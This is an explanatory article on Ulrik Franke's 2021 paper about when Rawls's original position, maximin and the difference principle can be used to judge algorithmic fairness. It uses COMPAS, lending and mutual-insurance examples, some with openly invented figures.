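# Ulrik Franke's "Rawls's Original Position and Algorithmic Fairness" (2021)

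## Rawls's original position and its use in algorithmic fairness

"Rawls's Original Position and Algorithmic Fairness" is a 2021 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* by Ulrik Franke, a researcher at RISE Research Institutes of Sweden. Franke asks when it is reasonable to use John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment from political philosophy, to judge whether automated decisions are fair. Computer scientists and philosophers had been drawing on Rawls for about a decade by then, so often that the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia called him "AI's favorite philosopher" in a 2019 Bloomberg column.

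### The thought experiment

Rawls, an American philosopher, set out the original position in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In it, a group of people must agree, once and for all, on the principles of justice for their society. If they knew their own wealth, race, sex, religion and talents, each could insist on principles that favoured people like themselves. So Rawls puts them behind a veil of ignorance, where they know none of these things, nor what they value in life. Samuel Freeman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, explains the veil's purpose by comparing Rawls with John Locke. The parties to Locke's social contract know who they are, and as a result most of them would probably sign away their equal political rights to a small class of propertied men.

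The parties do know general facts about economics, psychology and the other sciences. They also know that, whatever they turn out to value, they will need what Rawls calls primary goods: rights, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. In Rawls's version, they do not know how likely they are to end up in any particular position. They choose principles from a list Rawls provides instead of inventing them or bargaining over them. The list contains conceptions of justice from the Western tradition, including several kinds of utilitarianism, and the parties compare these in pairs until they agree unanimously on one.

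Their agreement governs the basic structure of society, which is the way its major institutions together distribute rights, duties and the gains of cooperation. Freeman counts the political constitution, the rules of property and contract, and the family among these institutions. Religion is not one of them, however much it influences people's lives, because societies can cooperate without a shared religion. Rawls puts the basic structure first because no society lasts without such institutions and because they shape people's prospects, and even their aims, from the start.

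Rawls argues that the parties would agree on two principles. The first gives everyone an equal right to a full set of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only under two conditions. The inequalities must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, so that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever family they were born into. Under the difference principle, the inequalities must also bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. By the least advantaged Rawls means the worst-off social group within the normal range, not the single unluckiest person.

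Rawls ranks his principles in a strict order, with liberty first, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle. No gain under a lower principle can justify a loss under a higher one, so a policy that made the poor richer by taking away their votes would be ruled out for violating their liberty. People can easily forget that the difference principle comes last when they take it out of the theory and implement it in code.

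The parties care about the worst-off group because any of them might turn out to belong to it. Rawls has them use the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is better than that of every other option. Suppose option A yields either 10 or 100, and option B yields either 20 or 30. Maximin ignores the chance of 100 and selects B, whose worst outcome is 20 rather than 10. Someone who considered each option's two outcomes equally likely and compared averages would choose A, with 55 against 25. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational parties would reason this way and would choose to maximise average utility rather than adopt Rawls's principles. Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor rule for most choices but defended it in the original position by appealing to three special conditions, on which Franke's first argument depends.

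Rawls thought a description of the original position could be trusted only if the principles it produces fit, or sensibly extend, convictions that people already hold firmly, such as the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust. Where the principles and convictions conflict, one revises either the description or the convictions, going back and forth until the principles and convictions agree. Rawls called that state reflective equilibrium.

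### What a classifier can get wrong

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people and groups fairly. Much of it concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. For example, a bank's software might predict which applicants will repay a loan, with "positive" meaning a prediction of repayment. A true positive is an applicant who gets the loan and repays it, and a true negative is one who is refused and would have defaulted. A false negative is an applicant who is refused but would have repaid, and a false positive is one who gets the loan but defaults. The false negative rate is the share of good payers whom the software rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom it accepts.

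Researchers often test for fairness by comparing such rates between groups, but different comparisons give different results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the field to a dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news site ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. Yet black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which met the maker's own standard of fairness. Computer scientists then proved that an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Choosing between the standards takes a view about what fairness requires, which counting more errors cannot provide. The encyclopedia describes the literature as having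 "a hole at its very center" where that view should be, and Rawls was an obvious source for one.

### How Rawls entered machine learning

The oldest of the technical works that Franke discusses has a thin connection to Rawls. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a fair classifier treats similar people similarly. They assume a metric, a number $d(x,y)$ for how far apart two people are with respect to the task at hand, and they let the classifier $M$ decide partly by chance. Their condition is

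$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ measures the gap between the two people's chances. If two loan applicants stand 0.1 apart in creditworthiness, their probabilities of getting the loan may differ by at most 0.1. Within that limit the bank can pursue any goal it likes. Nearly everything depends on the metric, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to one is among the hardest parts of their scheme. They cite Rawls for the idea that the metric should be public and open to discussion. They also call their approach "local": it deals with one allocation at a time, and they grant that local solutions do not generally add up to a just whole.

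Lepri and colleagues applied the stronger Rawlsian label in a 2018 review, which Franke quotes. They presented this work, together with that of Matthew Joseph and co-authors, as a mathematical version of fair equality of opportunity. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studies algorithms that must learn while they decide, as when a lender can find out whether a kind of applicant repays only by lending. The paper requires that the algorithm never favour a worse applicant over a better one, so it must give two applicants equal chances until the data show which is better. This requirement can increase the learner's losses, and for one class of problems the paper proves an exponential worst-case gap between the losses of fair and unfair learners.

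A companion paper from the same year first appeared as a preprint titled "Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning". Later versions, as Franke points out, do not mention Rawls explicitly, and they use the term "meritocratic fairness" instead. The new name fits better because the rule protects the better candidate against the worse regardless of how the better candidate came to be better, which is the question Rawls's principle is meant to address.

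Heidari, Loi and colleagues, in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, which they presented in 2019, took that question up directly. They divide the influences on a person's outcome into circumstances $c$, for which nobody should have to answer, and "effort" $e$, a label for everything that may legitimately make a difference, talent included. Rawlsian equality of opportunity then holds when

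$$F(\cdot \mid c, e) = F(\cdot \mid c', e),$$

that is, when people with the same effort face the same distribution of outcomes whatever their circumstances. In their example, Alice and Bob both have five years of education, so they should have the same prospects of a job. Equality of odds, the demand that error rates be equal across groups, turns out to be a special case. But it is one only on the assumption that everyone with the same true label is equally accountable for it. For the bank, this means treating all likely defaulters as equally answerable for their position, however they got there. The proof gives a popular statistic a Rawlsian pedigree for those who accept the assumption, and gives everyone else a reason to doubt the statistic.

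The original position entered discussions of algorithmic fairness through a debate about self-driving cars. Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) addresses emergencies in which every available manoeuvre endangers someone. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then takes the action that self-interested people would agree to from an original position. Leben, following Rawls, identifies this action by maximin. Suppose that braking gives the passenger a 99 per cent chance of survival and a pedestrian 40 per cent, while swerving gives them 60 and 70. Braking saves more people on average, but Leben's car would swerve because that raises the worst-placed person's chance to 60 per cent. Leben later extended the approach to other machines, such as search and rescue drones, in *Ethics for Robots*. Geoff Keeling's reply to the original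 proposal, *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), argues that there is reason to reject it as an account of how morality requires a car to distribute a risk of harm.

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, by Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), is the attempt that matters most for Franke's argument. It uses the veil to choose between predictive models, such as a neural network and a decision tree for setting salaries, rather than to choose principles for a society. An engineer imagines being one of the people whom the model will judge, without knowing which one, and the fairest model is the one that looks best from that position. The engineer does know how much each model benefits each person, and that they are equally likely to be any of these people. This makes it a veil of uncertainty, the term Franke uses for versions that admit probabilities.

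One of their examples shows how far this is from maximin. Model A gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each. Model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Someone who cared only about equality would choose A, but Heidari and colleagues prefer D, since four people gain clearly and the fifth loses very little. Their measure is the average of $b^{\alpha}$ over everyone the model judges, where $b$ is a person's benefit and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Each extra unit of benefit therefore counts for less than the one before, which is the standard way to represent risk aversion. With $\alpha = 0.5$, A scores about 0.89 and D about 1.00. Maximin favours A, because its worst-off person gets 0.8 rather than 0.78. It appears in their mathematics only as the limit when $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, far outside the range they use. Their chooser maximises expected utility with some risk aversion,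 and so is closer to Harsanyi's than to Rawls's.

The step from thought experiment to software is short. Training a model ordinarily means searching for the one with the smallest prediction error, or loss. Heidari and colleagues add a floor:

$$\min_{h} L(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(h) \ge \tau,$$

so the search returns the most accurate model $h$ among those whose average utility $U$ reaches the level $\tau$. For many common kinds of model a computer can solve this problem efficiently and exactly. They tried it on the COMPAS data, where "positive" here means the favourable label. A person who wrongly receives the unfavourable label gets a benefit of 0, a person whom the model labels correctly gets 1, and a person who wrongly receives the favourable label gets 1.5.

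As they raised the floor $\tau$, accuracy fell and the gaps in error rates between racial groups shrank. Some of that improvement is a by-product of how the model meets a higher floor, which is partly by giving more people the favourable label. If everyone receives that label, the groups cannot differ in false negatives. The floor also applies only to the average benefit, so a model can meet it while some individuals get nothing.

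Researchers continue to propose methods under Rawls's name. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists Rawlsian fairness as one of six types of fairness notion for incomplete demographic data. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) contains experiments with "Rawlsian" random forests and neural networks. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) applies the term to pricing that minimizes the highest price any customer pays.

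### Franke's question and answer

Franke asks when one can reasonably apply the original position to decisions about algorithmic fairness. Franke concludes that the thought experiment can be useful, provided that its users deal with four complications, and does not claim that this list is complete. The research and development fund of Länsförsäkringar, a Swedish insurance group, supported the work, and some of the paper's examples involve insurance claims.

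Applying Rawls's original position to algorithmic fairness raises four difficulties. The first is attitudes to risk, since people deciding about software may have no reason to be as cautious as Rawls's parties. The second is the scope of stakeholders. When a decision concerns a single product and not a whole society, someone has to decide who belongs behind the veil. The third is the definition of the least advantaged, because a careless choice can yield absurd results. The fourth is knowledge of probabilities. Rawls withholds it from the parties, but many fairness decisions are about error rates, which are probabilities.

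Franke concludes that the orthodox version of the original position, with maximin and the difference principle, is reasonable only for a comparatively small set of high-level decisions about AI governance, such as international conventions and national laws. Adapted versions can serve for the detailed choices that engineers make every day. Reflective equilibrium gives Franke another reason for caution. Rawls could check the principles against firm convictions about social justice, but convictions about algorithmic fairness are newer and much less settled. A surprising result from the original position might therefore count against either the convictions or the setup of the thought experiment.

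## Attitudes to risk and the scope of stakeholders

Rawls thought maximin was a poor rule for most choices. Anyone who uses it to choose software therefore has to show that this choice is unusual in the same ways as the choice in the original position. Franke thinks this is rarely possible.

### When maximin makes sense

Rawls names three conditions that favour the rule:

1. Ignorance: the people choosing have no good estimates of the relevant probabilities.
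2. Small upside: they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. Great downside: the other options could turn out so badly that they could not accept the result.

One of Rawls's examples shows why the upside and downside matter. One lottery ticket pays either nothing or 100, and another pays either 0.01 or 1. Someone following maximin would choose the second ticket, which is absurd for almost anyone. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a case in which the holder needs 0.01 to stay alive. The second ticket is then the sensible choice, although the payouts are the same.

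The parties in the original position are in a similar situation, settling the terms of their whole lives with no chance to renegotiate. Rawls's principles guarantee everyone basic liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate income, whereas utilitarianism would let some people lose these if others gained more. Rawls later said that ignorance plays a minor part in the argument and that the small upside and great downside are crucial, so Franke concentrates on the latter two at this stage.

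Whether the conditions hold depends on the available options as well as on how much is at stake. According to the encyclopedia, maximin would not be rational even in the original position if the alternative to Rawls's principles also guaranteed basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum. Rawls used maximin mainly to defend the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and needed other arguments for the difference principle.

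### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi, who had used a similar thought experiment before Rawls did, denied that the parties should follow maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job at home, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so maximin requires the New Yorker to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however good the job. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street, because a car might hit them.

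Rawls can agree about the flight, since he never recommended maximin for everyday life. But Harsanyi has another argument that applies to the original position itself. Someone who can have either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses will pick one of the bets, and the pick shows which result they treat as at least as likely. Parties who follow maximin likewise cannot avoid probabilities, Harsanyi argues. They act as if they were almost certain to become the worst-off person in society, and nothing justifies that estimate. A rational party would assume an equal chance, $1/n$, of being each of the $n$ members of society and would maximise expected utility,

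$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of person $i$. This is society's average utility, so the parties would choose a form of utilitarianism.

Harsanyi also objected to the results of the difference principle. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", not meant for how doctors treat patients or universities treat students. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept", arguing that a whole country allocating medical care faces the same choice and that morality does not change at any particular number of people.

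Rawls's reply matters for algorithms because most of them make decisions more like the doctor's than like those of a constitutional convention. Harsanyi also underrates the reply. The parties in the original position make a different kind of choice from the doctor's, because theirs sets the background for every later choice in their lives. This difference doesn't depend on how many people are involved.

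According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would be "foolishly reckless" to assume equal chances when basic liberties are at stake. Even someone who loves gambling should be cautious, because a person born into a repressive society might never get to gamble. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree more about moral ideals than about decision theory. Rawls excludes probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assumes equal chances to represent impersonality. Franke does not take a side, and the argument needs only Rawls's concession. If Harsanyi is right, maximin has even fewer uses than Franke allows.

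### From international conventions to supermarket shelves

Franke first applies the conditions to high-level decisions about AI governance. Researchers disagree about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, so decision-makers lack reliable probabilities and the possible losses are great. Franke doubts that the upside is small, given how much good AI might do, but says the argument for maximin still seems to apply, especially to irreversible decisions.

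Even this modest conclusion may be generous. The doubtful condition is one of the two that Rawls called crucial. Legislatures can repeal a law, whereas Rawls's parties can never revise their agreement. Rawls also wanted the parties to be ignorant of their own positions. Franke points to 36 documents on the ethics of AI and observes that the people behind such documents know more about their own positions than about future technology. A government with a large AI industry knows that it has one, and can favour it despite being uncertain about the future.

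Everyday engineering decisions are much further from the original position. They concern one product, for particular customers in a particular market, and competition makes engineers revise them repeatedly. Franke finds that most of them meet no more than one of the three conditions and that they call for different attitudes to risk.

Some caution is appropriate wherever mistakes can do great harm, as in courts, healthcare, military systems and self-driving cars, though it need not be as extreme as maximin. Insurance calls for caution even when the sums are small. People buy it because they prefer a small certain loss to a larger uncertain one, so the customers whose claims a system sorts into valid and invalid are risk-averse by definition. A mutual insurer belongs to its customers, so its owners are risk-averse too. Franke admits that few cases are this clear.

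Franke recommends taking risks in recommender systems. If someone has visited ten museums of impressionist painting, a cautious system will suggest an eleventh, while a more useful one will sometimes suggest things that the visitor turns out to dislike. Franke makes a similar point about art and science, where a program that only imitates existing work may waste its potential. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from the moves of human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and although it was the worse player at first, it eventually defeated AlphaGo. Failure does little harm in art and science, because people can put down a bad book or drop a line of research.

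Betting on horses is risky by design. A betting system that followed maximin would be useless because it would always advise against betting. Franke suggests cautiously setting aside a limited "thrills" budget and then spending it boldly.

Some of these cases may not involve risk-seeking as economists define it, which means accepting a gamble even when a safe alternative is worth more than the gamble's average payoff. Suppose that a familiar museum is worth 5 to a visitor, and that an unfamiliar one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. The unfamiliar museum averages 10, so a risk-neutral system would suggest it. If the better outcome were worth 8 instead of 20, the average would be 4, and only a risk-seeking system would suggest the unfamiliar museum. Horse betting fits the definition, since bettors on average lose money. The museum case and AlphaGo Zero may show only that maximin ignores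 large gains, but that is enough for Franke's argument against the rule.

Franke finds risk-neutrality appropriate for a motion detector that switches on the lights, a robot vacuum cleaner that recognises dust and a system that spots empty supermarket shelves. Each makes many decisions, and a mistake does little harm as long as other safeguards work. Risk-neutrality becomes more appropriate for financial investment the longer the investor can wait, though the stakes are high enough that some of the money should stay in safer assets.

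Repetition matters because good and bad results average out. In the earlier choice, option A yields 10 or 100, and option B yields 20 or 30. Over 100 independent draws at even odds, A yields 5,500 on average, while B yields at most 3,000. With 23 good draws, A beats B's best possible total, and the chance of getting fewer is below one in 100 million. Maximin nevertheless selects B for the whole series, because A would yield only 1,000 if all 100 draws were bad, while B would yield at least 2,000. That worst case becomes less likely as the number of draws grows, but maximin still bases the choice on it.

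### Whose risk?

Averaging helps someone who receives all the results, but many algorithmic decisions affect people who receive only one. Franke does not raise this objection, but it bears on the paper's contrast between unique, grave decisions and small, repeated ones. A bank makes thousands of lending decisions and can absorb its mistakes. An applicant whom it wrongly refuses may lose a house or a business, and the bank's good decisions about other people do not make up for that. Engineers can correct the software later, but that may be too late for the applicant. Since the veil of ignorance is supposed to make people consider the applicant's position, the applicant's single result seems to be the one that counts. Another bank might lend the money, but if all the banks use similar data and software, they may all make the same mistake.

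None of this justifies maximin, since Harsanyi could answer that expected utility already accounts for grave losses, such as losing a house, by assigning them a much lower utility. But the objection does show that the number of decisions a system makes cannot justify risk-neutrality by itself. The justification also depends on how badly a mistake harms the person affected and whether anything later compensates them. Risk-neutrality is therefore easy to justify for a system that scans shelves, but it may not be justified for one that grants loans.

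Another objection to several of Franke's examples is that they concern how much risk a system takes for its user, whereas fairness is about how benefits and burdens fall among different people. The museum visitor and the horse bettor are deciding how adventurous they want to be. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and gave reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule.

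Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, explain that a preference for fairness behind the veil can be modeled as aversion to the risk of turning out to be one person rather than another. Suppose that two people could have utilities of 2 each, or of 1 and 3. Someone indifferent to this risk ranks the two distributions equally, as Harsanyi would. Someone averse to it prefers the equal one, and as the aversion grows without limit, only the worst-off person counts, as in Rawls. This aversion can't be inferred from a visitor's taste for strange museums, since the same visitor might love surprises and still object to software that serves some users better by serving others worse.

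This limits Franke's first argument, which counts against engineers who adopt maximin because they think rational people behind a veil would choose it, but not against those who prioritise the worst-off group for some other reason. Rawls himself later defended the difference principle by appealing to reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should not gain at the expense of the less advantaged. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, notes that philosophers have given the reciprocity defence surprisingly little attention, and that it starts from an equal division of income and wealth. Engineers who relied on this defence would still have to explain why a principle that Rawls reserved for large-scale questions should apply to a single product.

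### Who belongs behind the veil

A recommender system raises questions of fairness once one considers people other than its user. Authors and publishers gain or lose by what it recommends, and a cautious system that keeps to familiar names is bad for unknown writers. Whether to represent these other people behind the veil is an example of the second complication, which Franke calls a boundary problem.

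Franke thinks that Rawls did not face this problem, because the original position includes everyone who belongs to a particular people. But the question of whom to include was less settled than this suggests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, *A Theory of Justice* set aside questions about international justice, disability and justice within the family, which Rawls later called "problems of extension". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* describes two disputes over who is represented. Susan Okin objected that Rawls's early description of the parties as "heads of families" left wives out. Other critics objected that his later agreement on international justice included representatives of societies instead of all the world's people. Still, Rawls had a default answer to who should be included, which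 the designers of a single product lack.

Franke's main example is software that, like COMPAS, predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. In their COMPAS experiment, Heidari and colleagues assign benefits to four groups, the true and false positives and negatives, which together include everyone whom the software classifies. Franke argues that taxpayers, potential victims and citizens in general should have a say too. Taxpayers pay to imprison people who would not have reoffended, potential victims suffer when courts release people who then reoffend, and all citizens live with the social and political harm from a system that people regard as unfair.

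Heidari and colleagues exclude these effects deliberately. They explain that their measure takes the perspective of the individuals subject to the algorithm, and contrast it with one that counts crimes prevented and the cost of detention. As a result, a classifier that gives every defendant the favourable label scores best on their measure alone, and only the separate aim of accuracy counts against it.

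An invented example shows that counting potential victims as stakeholders can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose that 40 of 100 defendants would reoffend and that courts detain everyone predicted to reoffend. On the scale from the COMPAS experiment, a perfect classifier gives each defendant a benefit of 1. Clearing everyone raises the average to 1.2, because the 40 who reoffend get 1.5 each. Now add one potential victim for each of the 40, with a benefit of 1 if no crime occurs and 0 if one does. The perfect classifier still averages 1, but clearing everyone averages only about 0.86. The measure's adjustment for risk aversion changes the figures slightly but not the order.

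The boundary problem also interacts with the attitude to risk. Someone who maximises average utility adds up small costs, so a slight tax rise for a million people could outweigh the imprisonment of one innocent defendant. Someone who follows maximin would ignore those taxpayers unless one of them were the worst-off person. Including taxpayers as stakeholders can therefore reverse the first person's decision without affecting the second's. Including the victims of violent crime could change both.

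Other applications have the same difficulty. Recruitment software affects applicants, but also the company's owners, its customers and the successful applicant's future colleagues. A system for assessing insurance claims affects the claimant and everyone else the company insures.

Designers can get practical help from Value Sensitive Design, an approach to technology that Batya Friedman developed in the 1990s. Its Envisioning Cards prompt a design team to think of stakeholders and consequences it might otherwise overlook. But identifying more stakeholders does not determine which of them should have a say, or how much each person's interests should count. Franke leaves that question open and calls for a principled account of whom to include and how to find them.

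The obvious way to define the stakeholders is as everyone the decision affects, but this is hard to apply because who becomes a victim or a prisoner depends on how strict the tool is. Counting everyone whom any of the options might affect avoids this difficulty, but for a tool that courts use, it would include almost everyone in society.

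## The least advantaged, knowledge of probabilities and the uses that remain

Once designers have settled who belongs behind the veil, they must still decide which of these people are the least advantaged before they can apply the difference principle. Franke uses an insurance example to show that a natural way of identifying them can make the principle forbid insurance altogether.

### The insurance example

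Franke sets the boundary problem aside by considering a mutual insurer and treating its policyholders as the only stakeholders. Software approves or rejects their claims, which are all for the same amount, $l$. The insurer pays approved claims in full and makes no profit. Each member pays a premium of $\pi l$, where $\pi$ is the number of approved claims divided by the number of members.

Franke gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 members, $l$ is 10,000, and 100 members make a claim. The software approves 85 claims, five of them wrongly. Paying all 85 costs 850,000, so the premium is 850.

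| Group | Members | Result with insurance | Result without insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 900 | −850 | 0 |
| Rightly paid (true positives) | 80 | −850 | −10,000 |
| Wrongly paid (false positives) | 5 | +9,150 | 0 |
| Rightly rejected (true negatives) | 10 | −850 | 0 |
| Wrongly rejected (false negatives) | 5 | −10,850 | −10,000 |

The five wrongly rejected members bear their whole loss and have also paid the premium. If they count as the least advantaged, the scheme violates the difference principle, because the worst result with insurance is 850 worse than the worst result without it. A single wrongful rejection would be enough to violate the principle, so hardly any real insurer would satisfy it.

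Franke considers this conclusion counterproductive and proposes counting only three groups: members who make no claim, those the insurer rightly pays, and those it rightly rejects. All of them end up at −850. Franke argues that they are better off with insurance because they prefer a certain premium to the risk of a large loss; otherwise they would not have bought a policy.

The proposal draws on *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls (1999) defines the least advantaged as the people least favoured by their family and class, natural endowments, and luck in life, "all within the normal range". Rawls wanted to leave out hard cases because pity for people whose lives are remote from ours can distort moral judgment. The difference principle is meant for people who take part in social cooperation. Franke's remedy treats wrongly rejected claimants as hard cases of this kind.

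### Prospects or results?

Rawls's text gives this remedy only limited support. When Rawls explains the normal range, he excludes people with unusual physical needs or psychological capacities. A wrongly rejected claimant may have neither, and has paid the premium like everyone else. Bad luck sets this person apart, and Rawls counts bad luck among the marks of the least advantaged. He also requires the luck to be within the normal range, and a misfortune that strikes one member in 200 might fall outside it. But Franke would then have to say how rare a misfortune must be before its victims are no longer counted among the least advantaged.

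The remedy also leaves out people whose valid claims are rejected, the group that fairness research studies most closely. If the software wrongly rejected 50 claims instead of five, the premium would fall to 400, and everyone in Franke's three groups would be better off. Anyone who also used the remedy to choose the software would therefore favour insurers that refuse valid claims. Franke uses it only to decide whether to have insurance at all, and discusses error rates separately.

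Franke also judges how well off the wrongly rejected are by their results, but judges the other groups partly by their prospects, meaning the risks they faced beforehand. If only results counted, the 900 members who made no claim would have been better off without insurance, since they would have kept their 850. The wrongly rejected, judged by prospects alone, gained from the scheme too, because they faced the same risks as everyone else when they joined.

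Rawls mostly writes in terms of prospects. The two principles apply to the expectations of representative people in each social position, not to how particular goods reach people "who may be identified by their proper names". On this reading nobody has to be left out. With insurance, every member starts with a 99 per cent chance of losing 850, a 0.5 per cent chance of losing 10,850 and a 0.5 per cent chance of gaining 9,150. Without insurance, every member has an 8.5 per cent chance of losing 10,000. A risk-averse person can sensibly prefer the insurance.

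Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, point out that Rawls did not address how the difference principle works when the resources each person will receive are uncertain. They distinguish two versions. The *ex ante* version calculates each person's average result and then looks at the lowest average. The *ex post* version finds the worst-off person's result in each possible state of the world and then averages these results:

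$$V_{\text{ante}} = \min_i \sum_s p_s x_i^s, \qquad V_{\text{post}} = \sum_s p_s \min_i x_i^s,$$

where $x_i^s$ is what person $i$ receives in state $s$, and $p_s$ is the probability of that state.

In their example, a bad state has a probability of 30 per cent. Under one policy, the first person gets −1 in the bad state and 4 otherwise, while the second always gets 2.5. Under the other, which partly insures the first person, the first person gets 1 in the bad state and 3 otherwise, while the second always gets 2. The policy without insurance is better on the *ex ante* version, by 2.5 to 2, but insurance is better on the *ex post* version, by 1.7 to 1.45. In Franke's example, by contrast, insurance is worse on the *ex post* version, because the software sometimes leaves people with both the loss and the premium. On the *ex ante* version, the options tie in money, since members lose 850 on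 average either way, and risk aversion breaks the tie in favour of insurance.

The choice of version matters even more when errors fall mainly on one group. Suppose that 200 members belong to a minority and suffer 17 of the 85 real losses, which is their proportionate share. They receive all five wrongful rejections and none of the wrongful payments. Each pays 850 and gets back 600 on average, which leaves them 250 worse off than without insurance. Judged by prospects, they are the least advantaged group, and the difference principle gives a reason to fix the software. Franke's three groups would conceal the problem because they leave out the five people whose valid claims are rejected.

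The *ex post* version would miss it as well. Mongin and Pivato compare a society in which one person always gets 1 and the other always gets 0 with one in which chance decides who gets the 1. The worst result is 0 in both, so the *ex post* version ranks them equally, although the second gives both people a chance. They recommend a weighted combination of the two versions.

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that an option with better prospects for everyone is not necessarily the better one. They discuss choices in which one option has a slightly higher expected value for everyone but leaves those who end up worst off substantially worse off. A member who has lost 10,850 may reasonably complain about the rejection even though everyone faced the same odds.

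Some philosophers think that examples like Franke's count against the difference principle itself. Gustafsson's *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2018) argues that the parties would reject it even without probabilities, because in some cases it is clearly in nobody's interest. *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2021) replies that Gustafsson's examples, about both the *ex ante* and the *ex post* versions, do not show this.

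Another remedy would keep the wrongly rejected in the calculation but not let their results alone decide it. Tungodden and Vallentyne stress in *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) that Rawls wanted the principle to combine benefits across the whole least advantaged group. Rawls suggested, for example, that this group could include everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median, and admitted that any such line would be somewhat arbitrary.

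In the insurer's case, the least advantaged group could be the 85 members who suffer a loss. Without insurance they lose 10,000 each, and with it they lose about 1,438 on average, so the scheme benefits them greatly. This kind of averaging is hard to preserve when a relative cutoff, such as average income, defines the group. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that, under several plausible conditions, the principle can then never prefer an option that gives the single worst-off person less. Defining the group by an event, such as suffering a loss, avoids their result because it uses no cutoff. But calculating the average requires knowing how many valid claims the software rejects, and Rawls's parties lack that kind of knowledge.

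### Error rates behind the veil

Suppose the insurer could replace its software with a more lenient classifier, which wrongly rejects only one claim but wrongly pays nine. It approves 93 claims, so the premium rises to 930. The member whose claim is wrongly rejected ends up at −10,930.

The strict classifier rejects 5 of the 85 valid claims, or about 6 per cent, and pays 5 of the 15 invalid ones. The lenient classifier rejects about 1 per cent of the valid claims and pays 60 per cent of the invalid ones. This is the usual trade-off in algorithmic fairness, where lowering one error rate tends to raise the other. Someone who follows maximin without probabilities compares only the worst results, which are −10,850 under the strict classifier and −10,930 under the lenient one. They therefore choose the strict classifier, even though it wrongly rejects five times as many people.

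Maximin can also rank a more accurate classifier no higher than a less accurate one. A classifier that made only two errors, one of each kind, would approve 85 claims and charge 850. Its possible results would be the same as those of the strict classifier, which makes ten errors, so maximin would rank the two equally.

Franke concludes that the parties in Rawls's original position cannot even express differences in error rates. An error rate is the share of cases that end in a given error, and for someone who might be any of the people concerned, that share is a probability. Rawls's parties don't know probabilities, so they can know that wrongful rejection is possible, but not whether it happens to one claimant in ten or one in ten thousand.

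Rawls considered a similar objection to the difference principle, which is that a penny's gain or loss to the worst-off could decide whether the better-off may gain a billion dollars. He replied that such choices do not arise in practice, because the principles apply to the basic structure as a whole, and equal liberties, fair opportunity and a competitive economy limit the inequalities that can occur. This reply does not help the insurer, whose engineers can choose between the two classifiers by changing how much evidence the software requires before it pays. Under maximin, a difference of 80 in the premium outweighs the 10,000 that each of four more members would receive.

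Franke slightly overstates the point, however. Parties who do not know any error rates could still adopt a general rule about them, such as requiring insurers to keep wrongful rejections rare. But they could not apply the rule to a particular classifier. Someone with more information would have to do that later.

### Keeping the veil or admitting probabilities

Franke offers two responses. One is to use the original position only for general principles about the basic structure, as Rawls intended. In AI, that would mean high-level governance, where Franke thinks people can state broad ethical principles without knowing particular probabilities. (Whether AI systems belong to the basic structure at all later became a dispute of its own.)

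The other response is to let the parties know the probabilities, as the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock did in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine people choosing the rules by which a society will make collective decisions for a long time. Nobody can predict which decisions will go their way, so everyone expects to win some and lose others. Self-interest then leads them to choose rules that serve people well across the whole series. This is the veil of uncertainty, and Heidari and colleagues' engineer is behind it too.

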